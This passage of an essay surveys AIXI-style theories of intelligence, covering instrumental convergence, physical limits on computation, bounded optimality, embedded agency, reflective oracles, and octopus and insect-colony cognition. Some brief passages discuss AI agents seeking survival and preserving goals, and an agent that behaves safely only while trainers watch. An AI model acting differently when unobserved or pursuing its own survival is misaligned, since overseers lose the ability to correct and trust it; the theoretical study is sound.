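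An agent that adds up rewards over millions of steps could take the same detour and lose little of its total reward. If each extra unit of energy brought it more reward, it would never have enough. How many resources a mind wants therefore depends on whether it can ever complete its goal and how long it is willing to wait.

### What holds for almost any goal

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, looks for a version of instrumental convergence that depends less on such details. He measures an agent's power by the range of outcomes, and of gambles between outcomes, that it can bring about. An agent with random goals is more likely to choose one situation over another if the first offers everything the second does and something more. If the first extends the range in every direction, as extra money or energy might, the agent is almost certain to choose it and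 would take a small risk to get it.

Tarsney thinks this supports survival as a common aim, because a living agent can bring about roughly the same outcome as if it had died, simply by doing nothing. It also supports gathering free information, which an agent can always ignore. But most real choices make some outcomes possible and rule out others, and Tarsney's measure often cannot rank such options. He expects it to be more useful for agents with a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power.

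Even survival and information don't benefit every agent. Information can harm the prediction-seeking agent because it brings surprises. An agent whose every remaining step has a negative reward would do better by dying than by living and doing nothing.

The prediction that holds most widely is that an agent will not give up useful options for nothing. It will often protect its present goals too. Whether it avoids death depends on how it values a life that ends compared with one that continues. Whether it deceives itself depends on whether its goal concerns the world or only its own observations.

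Natural selection settles some of what the model leaves open about evolved minds. A lineage whose members regularly died before reproducing would disappear, but selection favours survival only as a means to leaving descendants. A female octopus typically stops eating while she guards her eggs and dies around the time they hatch. A civilisation descended from animals like this might spread across many stars even if its members cared little about their own deaths.

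## Unlimited computation: how limits shape a mind

The agents that resemble AIXI, whether they seek reward, knowledge or survival, have unlimited computation to work out the consequences of all their possible plans. No animal or machine has this. Unlimited computation is therefore the assumption of AIXI that other minds are most certain to violate, and we may learn more about them from how their computation is limited than from the ideal.

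### Why AIXI is incomputable

To follow AIXI's equation exactly, an agent would have to run every program that could describe its world. There are infinitely many such programs, and leaving out the long ones would not solve the problem, because no algorithm can identify every short program that never produces its next output.

Suppose an agent with two buttons has run its programs for a million steps. The programs that have produced an output give the left button a total weight of 0.30 and the right button 0.25. One three-bit program, with a weight of 0.125, is still running. If it eventually predicts a reward from the right button, that button's total rises to 0.375 and it becomes the better choice. If it never produces anything, the left button is better. The agent can wait, but it may never find out which button is better. Hutter describes a procedure whose answers eventually settle on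 AIXI's action, but the agent can never be sure that they have settled, and the procedure is extremely slow.

AIXI also ignores how long a program takes to run. Hutter's example is RSA, a cipher that relies on the difficulty of factoring a large number into two primes. A program that tries every possible factor and then decrypts the message is short, so AIXI needs very little data to learn to break the cipher. For a large enough number, however, that program would run for longer than the age of the universe. Hutter considers separating learning from computing one of the key insights that made an elegant theory possible. A real creature can't separate them, because even a simple hypothesis is useless to it if the prediction arrives too late.

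### AIXItl

Hutter's computable version, AIXItl, considers only programs of at most l bits that take at most t steps per cycle. These programs are candidate policies, whereas AIXI's programs are candidate worlds. Each one proposes an action and also claims a future reward. It works like this:

1. Before its first action, the agent writes out every string of symbols of a chosen length and checks whether it is a valid proof that some program never overstates its expected reward. It keeps the programs that have such a proof.
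2. It discards any program longer than l bits.
3. In each cycle, it runs all the remaining programs on its history so far. If a program takes more than t steps, its claim counts as zero.
4. It takes the action proposed by the program with the highest claim, observes the result and starts the next cycle.

The proofs prevent AIXItl from relying on programs that overestimate their reward. Suppose one program proposes the left button and estimates a reward of 0.5, a second proposes the right button and estimates 0.7, and a third proposes the left button and estimates 100. If only the first two have proofs, AIXItl presses the right button.

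Hutter proved that AIXItl does at least as well as any program within the same limits, provided that a short enough proof shows the program never overestimates its future reward, and that we judge programs by these estimates. A reflex such as flinching often works for an animal without any estimate of future reward, but AIXItl would not select a program that worked the same way.

Each cycle takes about t × 2ˡ steps, since there are about 2ˡ programs and each may run for t steps. With 100-bit programs and 1,000 steps each, a single action takes about 10³³ steps. A hundred bits is only about 12 typed characters, which is too short for most useful programs. The agent searches for proofs only once, but that search takes even more steps. For proofs of length P, it takes about P² × 2ᴾ steps, or about 10³⁰⁷ if P is 1,000 bits. A proof about a program is typically much longer than the program.

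### Limits that hold everywhere

Faster computers would help only to a limited extent. In *Optimization Through Evolution and Recombination*, Bremermann (1962) conjectured that no system, "artificial or living", can process more than 2 × 10⁴⁷ bits per second per gram of its mass. He argued that a system can use no more energy than its mass contains, and that quantum uncertainty limits how finely it can distinguish energy levels in a given time. In *Computational capacity of the universe*, Lloyd used a related limit to estimate that the universe can have performed at most 10¹²⁰ elementary operations so far.

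The table compares these limits with the number of programs AIXItl would have to run, allowing just one bit or one operation for each.

| Program length | Number of programs | What could handle one bit or operation per program |
|---|---|---|
| 100 bits | 10³⁰ | A gram of matter at Bremermann's limit, in far less than a second |
| 309 bits | 10⁹³ | A computer with the mass of the Earth, over the age of the Earth |
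| 399 bits | 10¹²⁰ | The whole universe, over its history so far |
| 1,000 bits | 10³⁰¹ | Nothing |

Waiting would do little to change this. *Universal Limits on Computation* calculates that in a universe whose expansion is accelerating, as ours appears to be, any computer's future capacity is finite and comparable to Lloyd's figure for the past.

Energy is a more practical constraint. In 1961 Rolf Landauer argued that erasing a bit of information releases at least a certain amount of heat, proportional to the temperature. *Experimental verification of Landauer's principle linking information and thermodynamics* (2012) reports a test of this. At room temperature, the minimum is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, according to *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026). At that power, a perfectly efficient device would need about six years to erase one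 bit for every possible 100-bit program. Doing the same for 200-bit programs would take the Sun's entire output for about 380,000 years.

The computation needed doubles with every extra bit of program length, so any mind in our universe, however old or advanced, must leave nearly all of AIXI's hypotheses unexamined. A colder computer would use less energy, and Landauer's limit doesn't apply to a computer that never erases anything, but no such saving makes up for the doubling.

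Some hard problems are still within reach. Bremermann cites Minsky's estimate of 10¹²⁰ possible sequences of moves in chess, yet computers play chess extremely well while examining only a tiny fraction of them. The physical limits rule out exhaustive search, so capable minds differ largely in which shortcuts they take.

### The best program for a given brain

If no mind can be AIXI, one alternative is to ask what the best possible mind would be for a particular piece of hardware. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), call this bounded optimality. An agent is bounded-optimal if it runs the program

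$$p^* = \arg\max_{p \,\in\, \mathcal{L}_M} V(p, M, \mathbf{E})$$

M is the hardware, ℒ_M is the set of programs it can run, and V is the expected value of running program p on M in the set of environments **E**. AIXI is defined by the best action at each moment, while this definition is based on the best program and counts the time the program spends computing. A chess program that searched every line of play to the end would find the best move but lose on time under tournament rules. Russell and Subramanian note that it could take 10⁵⁰ times too long.

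In one of their examples, an agent has three methods for reaching a decision. The better methods take longer, and the deadline is equally likely to come at any moment in the next ten seconds. If it comes before the method has finished, the agent gets nothing. The last two columns give the average result of using each method alone, first at the original speed and then on hardware twice as fast.

| Quality of decision | Time needed | Average at original speed | Average at double speed |
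|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2 seconds | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 5 seconds | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| 0.7 | 7 seconds | 0.21 | 0.455 |

The slower agent should use the second method and the faster one should use the third. Running several methods in sequence does no better here. So two minds with the same goal in the same world can have good reason to think differently just because one is faster.

Psychologists use a related approach called resource-rational analysis, which tries to explain human thinking as the best use of limited computational resources. Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, describes a version in which a mind chooses the computation c that maximises

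$$\max_a \mathbb{E}_{p_c(x \mid a)}[u(x)] - \text{cost}(c)$$

Here a is an action, u(x) is the utility of outcome x, and p_c is the mind's estimate of the probabilities after carrying out the computation. Suppose an animal can expect 0.6 units of food if it acts at once, 0.8 if it thinks for a minute and 0.85 if it thinks for two. If it loses 0.1 units for each minute of thinking, the net values are 0.6, 0.7 and 0.65, so it should stop thinking after one minute.

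Griffiths uses limits on computation to explain why people seem irrational to many psychologists but impressive to computer scientists. Limited resources force people to take shortcuts that cause errors, but also to become very good at using those resources. This explanation overlaps with ecological rationality. However, researchers can easily adjust the assumed effort of thinking after the fact, as they can a utility function, so they need to measure it independently.

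Evolution may also fail to find the best program for a brain. Bremermann gives an example with two genes, each with two forms, 0 and 1. An animal with 0 for both has a fitness of 1/2, one with a 0 and a 1 has a fitness of 0, and one with 1 for both has a fitness of 1. A population that starts with 0 for both genes cannot improve by changing one gene at a time. With more genes, it may need many changes at once, and the number of combinations soon becomes too large to search. An evolved mind may therefore be stuck with a design well short of what its neurons could support.

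### Short lives, small brains and slow speech

Griffiths argues that three limits explain much of what seems distinctive about human intelligence.

The first limit is time. A human life provides less than a million hours of experience, so people must learn to recognise things such as tigers from a few examples rather than thousands. To do this, they need strong expectations before they start learning. Griffiths suggests that evolution supplies these, roughly as training on a large dataset prepares an AI system for a new task. Machines can learn from far more data. The language model GPT-3 trained on over 400 billion tokens (words or parts of words), which Griffiths compares to more than 5,000 years of continuous speech.

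The length of a life also affects how much a creature should explore. Suppose the left button always gives a reward of 0.2. An untested right button has a 1 per cent chance of always giving 1; otherwise it always gives 0 and does no harm. A creature with 24 presses remaining should keep pressing the left button, but one with 25 or more should try the right button once. With 10,000 presses remaining, the right button is worth trying even if its chance of success is only about 1 in 40,000. So a very long-lived species might try things that seem pointless to us, at least where mistakes are not fatal.

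The second limit is computation. A single brain has a fixed capacity, so people break problems into parts and set subgoals. For a Rubik's cube, computers have found a solution of at most 20 moves from every starting position, but the solutions fill an enormous table and have little structure. The fastest human solvers need around 50 moves and use methods that fit in a short booklet. Griffiths argues that with enough computation, a mind could plan all the way to its final goal without subgoals. He thinks this is why expert Go players found some moves by AI programs alien.

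Minsky also derived subgoals from scarcity in his economics argument, but he expected all intelligent aliens to have them. In Griffiths's version, whether a mind has subgoals depends on how scarce computation is. Given the physical limits, no mind could plan everything to the end, so I expect subgoals of some kind to be very common, though they might be too large or too distant for a human to notice.

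The third limit is on communication. People cannot copy the contents of one brain into another, so they rely on language, teaching, writing and institutions to build up knowledge over generations. A mind that could copy itself would need these much less. Griffiths remarks that being eaten by a tiger might not be a bad outcome for an intelligent system that had already passed its data to another copy.

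These limits apply to all animals, and presumably to most creatures that evolve elsewhere with separate bodies and short lives. Minds with no common ancestor could therefore resemble each other because they face the same limits. Griffiths gives the example of an autonomous space probe with little power and a slow connection to Earth, which he expects to share some human characteristics. By the same reasoning, a biological species whose members could exchange memories directly might think less like us than the probe would.

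Limits could also produce a preference for simplicity. *Less is More* (2025) treats the brain's limited capacity as a design principle that favours simple, economical representations. A creature with little memory cannot store a complicated hypothesis, so it may favour short ones even if it has nothing like AIXI's prior.

### Lawrence's ratio

In *Living Together*, Lawrence (2017) quantifies the third limit with an "embodiment factor", which is an intelligence's computing power divided by the rate at which it can communicate. His figures are rough, and the one for the brain's computing power is an estimate of the computing power needed to simulate a brain.

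| | Desktop computer | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per second | 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁸ |
| Bits communicated per second | 10⁹ | 100 |
| Embodiment factor | 10 | 10¹⁶ |

If each operation produced one bit worth reporting, the computer would need ten seconds to report one second of its work, and the human would need about 300 million years.

Lawrence argues that people make up for this by modelling each other. In one of his examples, a man comes home to find his partner sitting in silence and goes to make her favourite hot drink. When she hears the kettle, she realises that he knows her mother has died, and bursts into tears. The sound carries almost no information, but it means a great deal because each already has a detailed model of the other.

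The ratio ignores vision, through which people take in far more than they do by reading or listening. It also rises when a computer gets more processors without a better connection, even though this doesn't make the computer any more like a person.

Lawrence's own work includes a test case for this idea, the French journalist Jean-Dominique Bauby, who was almost completely paralysed by a stroke and dictated a book by blinking. The course notes *R255* put his rate at about one word every two minutes, or six bits per minute, whereas Lawrence (2026) gives 2,000 bits per minute for ordinary human communication. Bauby's ratio therefore rose more than 300-fold, yet his book is recognisably the work of the same kind of mind. This suggests that slow communication shapes minds over a lifetime or many generations, and that the ratio at any one moment is a poor guide to how a mind works.

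### Where people and language models fail

If limits shape minds, people and machines should make different mistakes where their limits differ. *Mind Your Step (by Step)* (2025), by Ryan Liu, Jiayi Geng, Griffiths and colleagues, compares the two on six kinds of task from psychology that people do worse on when they deliberate or put their thoughts into words. In one, people see strings of letters that follow hidden rules and then judge whether new strings follow the same rules. The researchers gave versions of these tasks to AI models, with and without written step-by-step reasoning.

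In three of the six tasks, reasoning clearly made the models worse too. The largest drop was 36.3 percentage points, from GPT-4o answering directly to o1-preview, a model trained to reason before it answers. The effects were mixed in the other three tasks. One of these was choosing between apartments with many features. People may struggle with this because they cannot keep all the features in mind, but a model does not share this limit because it can refer back to the full description.

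The result fits Griffiths's account fairly well, but it is weak evidence about minds in general. The models are from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently. They also learned from human writing, so they could have picked up some human weaknesses from it. Genewein and colleagues similarly note that training on human data seems to give models some grasp of human abstractions, even though the models don't have the limits that may have produced those abstractions.

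### Are all minds equal except in speed and memory?

The physicist David Deutsch rejects the idea that minds could differ in any deep way. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that humans are universal explainers, meaning that they can in principle create any explanation that any mind can. The argument is roughly this:

1. A universal computer can run any program, given enough time and memory.
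2. The ability to create explanations is universal in a similar way, so a mind that has it can come to understand anything that is understandable.
3. Humans have this ability, and can use tools to increase their speed and memory.
4. Therefore, no alien or machine could have ideas that humans could never understand.

The first step is well established, but the second is more doubtful because nobody has specified a program that creates explanations in Deutsch's sense, so nothing has been proved about what such programs can do. Running a program is also different from understanding it, since a person could carry out every step of an alien's reasoning with pencil and paper and have no idea what it was about.

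Even if Deutsch is right, his claim concerns what a mind could compute, and to predict its behaviour we need to know what it does compute. Russell and Subramanian similarly distinguish computable behaviours, which some program would eventually produce, from the much smaller set of feasible behaviours, which a program on the actual hardware can produce in time. A person performing one step per second would need about 32 years for a calculation of a billion steps, which an ordinary computer finishes in about a second. In the random-deadline example, doubling the speed was enough to change which method was best.

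Two universal computers can also run different learning programs. Putnam's construction shows that every computable learner has patterns it never learns to predict, and more memory does not remove them unless the learner changes its program. Deutsch would probably reply that people can criticise and replace their own ways of thinking. If so, his argument gives us reason to hope that we could eventually understand an alien, but we can't use it to predict what the alien will do when we meet it.

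### Does an unreachable ideal still inform?

Genewein and colleagues' comparison of AIXI with thermodynamics is fair up to a point, but thermodynamics is more useful to engineers than AIXI is to anyone who studies minds. An engine that takes in heat at 600 kelvin and releases it at 300 kelvin can turn at most half of that heat into work, whatever its design. Engineers can calculate this limit, measure how close an engine comes to it, and see that a hotter source would raise it. Nobody can calculate AIXI's score exactly, and the score depends on the reference machine. We therefore cannot say, for example, that a crow reaches 10 per cent of AIXI's score and a human 20 per cent.

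AIXI may still be useful as a source of ideas. Hutter argues that a formal theory, even an incomputable one, is often a great step towards solving a problem, and that his theory reduces the problem of AI to questions about computation. One idea from AIXI is that exploration can follow from planning alone, even in agents with only two hypotheses. Researchers have also built practical methods by restricting the set of hypotheses.

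Russell and Subramanian suspect, without proof, that idealised designs are poor starting points for finding the best bounded ones. The Rubik's cube supports their suspicion. The table of perfect solutions gives the fewest moves needed to solve the cube, but someone who studied the table would be unlikely to guess that people solve the cube one side or layer at a time.

Some researchers now apply thermodynamics to intelligence. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025) uses Landauer's principle to derive lower bounds on the energy that an intelligent system needs. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* proposes measuring efficiency in bits per joule, but warns that comparisons are meaningful only if researchers agree on where the system ends, how long they observe it and which uses of energy they count. It also says the limits are far beyond what current hardware achieves, so for now they constrain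 real minds only loosely.

Bounded optimality makes more specific predictions than AIXI, but it requires knowing a mind's hardware and surroundings. For an extraterrestrial, we might know neither. We might still be able to estimate how much energy it uses, how long it lives or how fast its parts exchange signals, and each of these would narrow down how it could think. If signals took years to travel between its parts, for example, each part would have to make most decisions alone.

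## The boundary between an agent and its world

If the parts of a mind have to decide separately, it may be unclear whether it is one mind or several. This question doesn't arise for AIXI, which is defined as a single agent whose thinking the world cannot interfere with. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but does not think the game is running their brain.

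*Embedded Agency* (2019) calls agents like AIXI dualistic and contrasts them with embedded agents, which are smaller than their environment and made of similar parts. Any mind we could meet would be embedded, so we need to know how much of the theory still holds when the agent is part of its world.

### The anvil

*The Problem with AIXI* is a dialogue between a critic and an imaginary defender of the model. The critic's main example is that AIXI might drop an anvil on its own hardware. AIXI could predict exactly how the anvil will fall and what a sensor pointed at its memory will report. But none of its hypotheses describes the machine that chooses its actions, so AIXI assumes it will keep choosing them after the impact, with its memory intact. The critic suggests that it might even expect to see better without its camera lens.

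AIXI assigns some probability to its observations ending, which Martin and colleagues interpret as the chance of death. The critic argues that nothing connects this ending with the anvil. A program that matches everything AIXI has seen and then stops at the impact needs an extra instruction to stop, so a program that continues is shorter. If that instruction takes 20 bits, stopping is initially about a million times less likely than continuing.

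The defender proposes training AIXI with small punishments whenever it goes near an anvil or a cliff. The critic objects that AIXI would learn what its trainers consider dangerous, and they may be wrong. AIXI might also notice that punishments come only when a trainer's hand is near the punishment button, and try the cliff when nobody is there.

The critic seems to overstate the case about death. Suppose AIXI has seen anvils crush other robots, whose cameras then sent only blank images. A short program that predicts this from the laws of physics would also predict blank images from AIXI's own camera, without needing extra instructions. AIXI could then expect no further reward and leave the anvil alone, even though it had no concept of ceasing to exist.

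Changes to the agent's reasoning are harder to handle. AIXI's equation maximizes over actions at every future step, so AIXI plans as if it will still be the one choosing. Suppose it has ten button presses left, and each press earns 1 point on the right button and nothing on the left. A visitor offers it 3 points for permission to rewire its hardware, after which it will always press left. AIXI values the offer at 13 points (the 3 offered plus 10 from pressing right) and refusal at 10, so it accepts and ends up with 3. It would refuse if it had evidence that its signals would stop reaching the buttons, but that isn't the same as knowing that it would choose differently.

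People face similar risks from drugs and brain damage, but they can see what happens to others and conclude that the same would happen to them. The critic argues that AIXI cannot draw this conclusion, because it does not model itself as one mind among many.

### Missing from its own list

AIXI's hypotheses include every computable world and no others. AIXI itself is incomputable, so none of its hypotheses is a world that contains AIXI. The guarantees about AIXI's learning assume that the true world has a nonzero prior probability. If that probability is zero, no amount of evidence can raise it.

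AIXItl, Hutter's computable version of AIXI, still has this problem because it is far too slow to be one of the programs it considers.

When two AIXI agents interact, each is part of the other's environment, but AIXI's hypotheses don't include an environment that contains another AIXI. Each agent might still predict many of the other's moves, though it isn't guaranteed to learn to predict them all.

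In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed what such a guarantee would make possible for players who repeat a known game forever and learn about each other by Bayes' rule. If all players start by giving the others' actual policies some probability, which Kalai and Lehrer called a grain of truth, their play approaches a Nash equilibrium, where no player could gain by changing only their own policy. The grain of truth problem is to find a large class of policies that also contains the best policies for agents who believe that the others' policies belong to that class.

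*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) describes a small class of policies that contains the best response to a player's beliefs about the other player. Two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each believes that the other will cooperate until some unknown date, or until someone defects, and will defect from then on. The best response is to cooperate until the other player seems likely to defect soon, and then to defect. This policy is also in the class. If the players also consider the policy of copying the opponent's last move, the best response is no longer in the class.

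*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) explains why adding the missing policy does not help. If agent 2 considers agent 1's best policy, agent 2's beliefs change, and its own best policy may change too. Agent 1 then has to consider that new policy, which changes agent 1's beliefs, and so on. The class of policies must therefore already contain the best responses to itself.

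### An agent that its world computes

The most radical repair removes the boundary altogether. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, assume that the environment runs the agent's program, limits its memory and speed, and can rewrite or destroy it. The value of an agent is then

$$V(\pi_{<t}) = \sum_{\pi_t} \rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_{<t})\,\bigl[\gamma_t\, u(\pi_{1:t}) + V(\pi_{1:t})\bigr]$$

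Here π_t is the agent's entire state at step t, and ρ is the probability that the world turns the agent's earlier states into π_t. The utility function u assigns a value to the agent's history, and γ_t sets how much step t counts. Unlike AIXI's equation, this one has no "max" for future actions, because the world's laws determine everything that happens after the start. The only choice is the initial program, whose length is limited.

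Orseau and Ring illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to simple rules. The agent starts as a small square of cells, and its utility is 1 while a certain pattern inside it, its "heart", survives. Moving patterns called gliders can destroy the heart. Suppose the heart has a 90 per cent chance of surviving each step under one initial program, and a 99 per cent chance under another that dodges gliders. On average, the heart lasts nine steps under the first and 99 under the second. The program that dodges scores higher under the equation, even if nothing inside it represents the heart or the idea of dying. The heart may also drift out of the original square, so there may soon be no clear line around the agent.

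Orseau and Ring's definition describes evolved minds better than AIXI does, since evolved minds are also products of the world they live in. Orseau and Ring prove little about the definition, but they do point out that once the world can read an agent's program, no reward-seeking agent can do as well as every other agent in all environments. For any such agent, there is an environment that gives it no reward and gives every other agent full reward.

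The framework's main drawback is that nobody knows ρ, which stands for the universe we live in. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) adds that the framework includes no way to calculate ρ from observations. Wyeth and Hutter think the framework captures all the problems of embeddedness but makes so few assumptions that it may not be a useful theory of intelligence.

An agent that can rewrite itself also has to reason about its successors. *New paper* (2014), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a problem that Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares found in one model of such agents. An agent that trusts its future versions too readily can put off an important task forever, because each version leaves the task to the next.

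### Questions about oneself

Leike and colleagues keep AIXI's separation between agent and environment but enlarge its list of hypotheses. They use a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that any program can query about whether some program, possibly itself, has more than a given probability of outputting a 1.

Such questions can lead to a paradox. Suppose a program queries an oracle about whether the program itself is more likely to output 1 than 0, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Any fixed answer would be wrong. A reflective oracle avoids the contradiction by answering yes or no at random with equal probability. The program then outputs 1 exactly half the time, so neither answer is wrong.

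A reflective oracle also helps two agents who are trying to outguess each other. In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin. The first player wins if the sides match, and the second wins if they differ. If each could predict the other's move with certainty, both would expect to win, but only one can. With a reflective oracle, each can expect heads and tails to be equally likely without contradiction.

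The construction assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that there are finitely many possible actions and observations. Leike and colleagues proved that the class of policies that use the oracle includes every computable policy, as well as the best policies for agents that consider the whole class. They also proved that some reflective oracle is limit computable, which means a program can make successive guesses that approach the oracle's answers, though nobody can tell how close the guesses are.

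A grain of truth is not enough if the agents also have to learn the rules of the game. Leike and colleagues construct an example in which one player of matching pennies repeats heads, heads, tails forever, while the other always shows heads. The first wins two-thirds of the rounds and the second wins the rest. Either could win every round by exploiting the other's pattern, but neither does, because each has a dogmatic prior under which any change of policy would probably end all reward.

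The proposed remedy is Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random in proportion to its weight, follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while, and then picks again. Such agents explore enough that each is eventually very likely to play within any chosen margin of its best response. As with BayesExp and AIQI, this much exploration could kill a mortal creature.

In Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, the players know the game and do not use Thompson sampling. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) write that the 2016 paper did not fully solve this problem. Their paper, *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, supplies the missing proof. In matching pennies, players who care almost entirely about the next round end up showing heads about half the time, although Bayes' rule does not require them to randomise.

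Earlier theorems seemed to rule out such a result. John Nachbar had shown that no class of policies can meet four reasonable conditions at once. One condition is that for every random policy in the class, the class also contains a predictable policy that always makes a move the random policy is fairly likely to make. Wyeth and colleagues' class breaks this condition because it contains random policies with no such predictable counterpart.

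These agents still need unlimited computation, but the shared oracle is a greater obstacle to applying the result to strangers. More than one reflective oracle is possible, and the proofs require all the players to consult the same one. Wyeth and colleagues describe this as selecting a commonly known solution to the players' beliefs about each other. People who grew up together may have something similar in their shared customs, but two species from different planets would have no obvious way to agree on an oracle before they met.

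### Agents that predict themselves

In another approach, an agent predicts its own actions along with everything else. Wyeth and Hutter examine the most direct version, which they call joint AIXI. It applies Solomonoff's prior to the whole history, as if one program produced both the actions and the observations.

Wyeth and Hutter prove that joint AIXI can fail in a world that any person would find easy, where each observation repeats the agent's last action. For some sequences of actions, joint AIXI never becomes sure of this rule, while ordinary AIXI learns it whatever the actions are. The failure may not matter in practice, because the sequences that cause it are incomputable and joint AIXI might never choose them. A standard rescaling of the probabilities also removes the problem in worlds without chance. Wyeth and Hutter leave open whether joint AIXI would behave well in ordinary environments.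 They consider AIXI with a reflective oracle an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach, though it has unlimited computation and they are unsure how it would treat self-improvement.

Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, is uncertain about its own policy as well as its environment. It predicts what it will probably do later and picks the best next action given that prediction. Wyeth and colleagues think human planning is arguably similar, because people make plans without knowing which strategy they will follow. Such an agent could value the visitor's offer correctly. If it had learned that rewired machines always press left, it would expect 3 points from accepting and 10 from refusing.

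Meulemans and colleagues combine self-prediction with a universal prior. Each hypothesis in their framework is a whole universe that includes the agent, so the agent's actions can be evidence about what similar agents will do. They discuss a game in which two copies of an AI each choose to cooperate or defect. For example, each copy might get 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, but if only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0.

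| Probability that the other player makes the same choice | Expected points from cooperating | Expected points from defecting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 0.7 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| 0.9 | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 |

Meulemans and colleagues' agents cooperate here when this probability is above 5/7. Ordinary AIXI defects because it treats its choice as giving no information about the other player's. Many decision theorists would also defect, since neither choice causes the other and a player does better by defecting whatever the other does.

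Meulemans and colleagues introduce a device called a reflective universal inductor to make the agents' predictions of each other consistent. It answers queries about the agent's own predictions, including predictions about agents that use the same device. They prove that the device exists and that its predictions become accurate in every universe in a class that includes all computable universes. However, all agents using the device must have the same prior and can plan only a limited number of steps ahead. A version based on reflective oracles avoids both restrictions, but the oracle assigns the missing probability arbitrarily when a program might never give an answer.

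A simplicity prior also leads these agents to expect strangers to resemble them, because a universe whose inhabitants are alike has a shorter description than one whose inhabitants have nothing in common. This is a sensible starting assumption for copies of one AI, or for relatives that share genes, but it could be a mistake for an agent meeting an alien. In a prisoner's dilemma, an agent that thinks the other player is 90 per cent likely to make the same choice will cooperate. If the true probability is 50 per cent, it will average 1.5 points, whereas defecting would have averaged 3.

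### Computational dualism

Bennett (2023), in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, argues that AIXI's problems come from a wider mistake, which is to think of an intelligent program as existing apart from its hardware. He compares this to Descartes' view that an immaterial mind controls a material body. Bennett writes an agent's performance as f₃(f₂(f₁)), where f₁ is the program, f₂ is whatever interprets it, and f₃ is the world in which it pursues its goals. Performance depends on f₂ as well as f₁, so he concludes that claims about how well a program performs on its own are subjective.

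For example, suppose that only the left button gives a reward, and that one program always outputs 0 while another always outputs 1. If a 0 moves the robot's arm to the left, the first program always gets the reward and the second never does. Swapping two wires so that a 1 moves the arm to the left reverses their ranking.

The argument counts against ranking programs alone, but not against ranking complete systems of program and hardware. Differences in wiring also matter less for agents that learn. If the wires were swapped, a program that switches after a failure would lose one press and then do as well as before. Dependence on the wiring becomes serious when an agent cannot safely test its options, and the same is true of dependence on the choice of reference machine.

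Bennett's alternative has no separate program. He starts with the possible states of the environment and treats a fact as the set of states in which it is true. A body can deal with only a finite number of facts, which he calls its abstraction layer. A task consists of situations and the responses that count as correct in them, and a policy is a constraint on responses. When several policies fit the examples, the agent should choose the weakest, meaning the one that rules out the least. Suppose small red berries were safe for an animal and green ones made it ill. "Eat only red berries" and "eat only small red berries" both fit, and under Bennett's rule the animal should choose the first because it rules out less. If all tasks are equally likely, he argues, no other rule lets an agent learn from fewer examples.

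The assumption about tasks is the most doubtful part. Bennett argues that any other assumption would imply that the environment favors some goals over others. But an animal's tasks are not a fair sample of all conceivable tasks, since it has to find food every day and never faces most of the others. His definition also counts each response as either correct or incorrect, so any differences in degree have to go into the definition of the task.

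The choice of abstraction layer also affects Bennett's measure of weakness, which counts the possible descriptions consistent with a policy. Suppose two policies each allow eight descriptions, and a creature gains a new sense that registers one more fact. If that fact is compatible with every description the first policy allows but with none that the second allows, the first now allows 16 descriptions and the second still allows eight. A different new sense might give the second policy the higher count. Bennett's upper bound on intelligence therefore applies to one abstraction layer at a time. A body's layer is a physical fact, unlike a choice of programming language, but it does not give a common scale for comparing an octopus with a human.

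*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) treats the environment as a universal computer that simulates the agent, and uses that same computer as the reference machine. All the inhabitants of one world would then share a reference machine, much as in Özkural's proposal to use the physical universe, but they might not know what it was.

### Eight arms

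Even when a model places the agent inside the world, we still have to decide which part of the world is the agent. Leuenberger (2017), in *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind*, considers a person with damage to the visual cortex, which processes sight. The eyes send the same signals as before, but the person's experience is different. He concludes that sensory signals do not fully describe what a mind experiences, and that we could regard any flow of data within the brain as one part observing another.

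Where to draw the boundary of an agent is partly an empirical question, as the octopus shows. It has about 500 million neurons, roughly two-thirds of them in its arms. In 2001 Germán Sumbre and colleagues reported that touch or an electric current could make an arm extend even after its connection to the brain had been cut, with almost the same movement as in an intact animal. The arm itself seems to contain the basic program for this movement.

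The brain can nevertheless direct an arm. In 2011 Tamar Gutnick and colleagues trained octopuses to reach with a single arm into one of three compartments, guided by a visible mark. The route took the arm out of the water, so the arm could not find the food by taste. Six of the seven octopuses learned the task.

We could treat the whole octopus as one agent with flexible limbs, or treat the brain as the agent and the arms as a part of its environment that carries out orders in its own way. AIXI's framework allows both descriptions, but they give the agent different actions and observations. The first is probably better for predicting where the octopus will go, and the second for explaining how it gets an arm around a rock.

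### Colonies and swarms

An ant colony consists of many bodies but can make a single choice. In 2012 Takao Sasaki and Stephen Pratt offered *Temnothorax* ants either two nests or eight, half of them good and half poor. Lone ants chose less well when there were eight nests, but colonies handled the larger number better than lone ants did. In a colony, each ant visited only a few of the nests, so none had to keep track of them all.

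Honeybee swarms do something similar when they look for a new home. Thomas Seeley and Susannah Buhrman gave swarms a choice of five boxes, one with an ideal volume of 40 litres and four with only 15 litres. The swarms chose the large box in four trials out of five. Random choices would do this well in only about one in 150 sets of five trials. Scouts dance more for a better site, which attracts other scouts until enough of them gather there, so no bee has to compare all five boxes.

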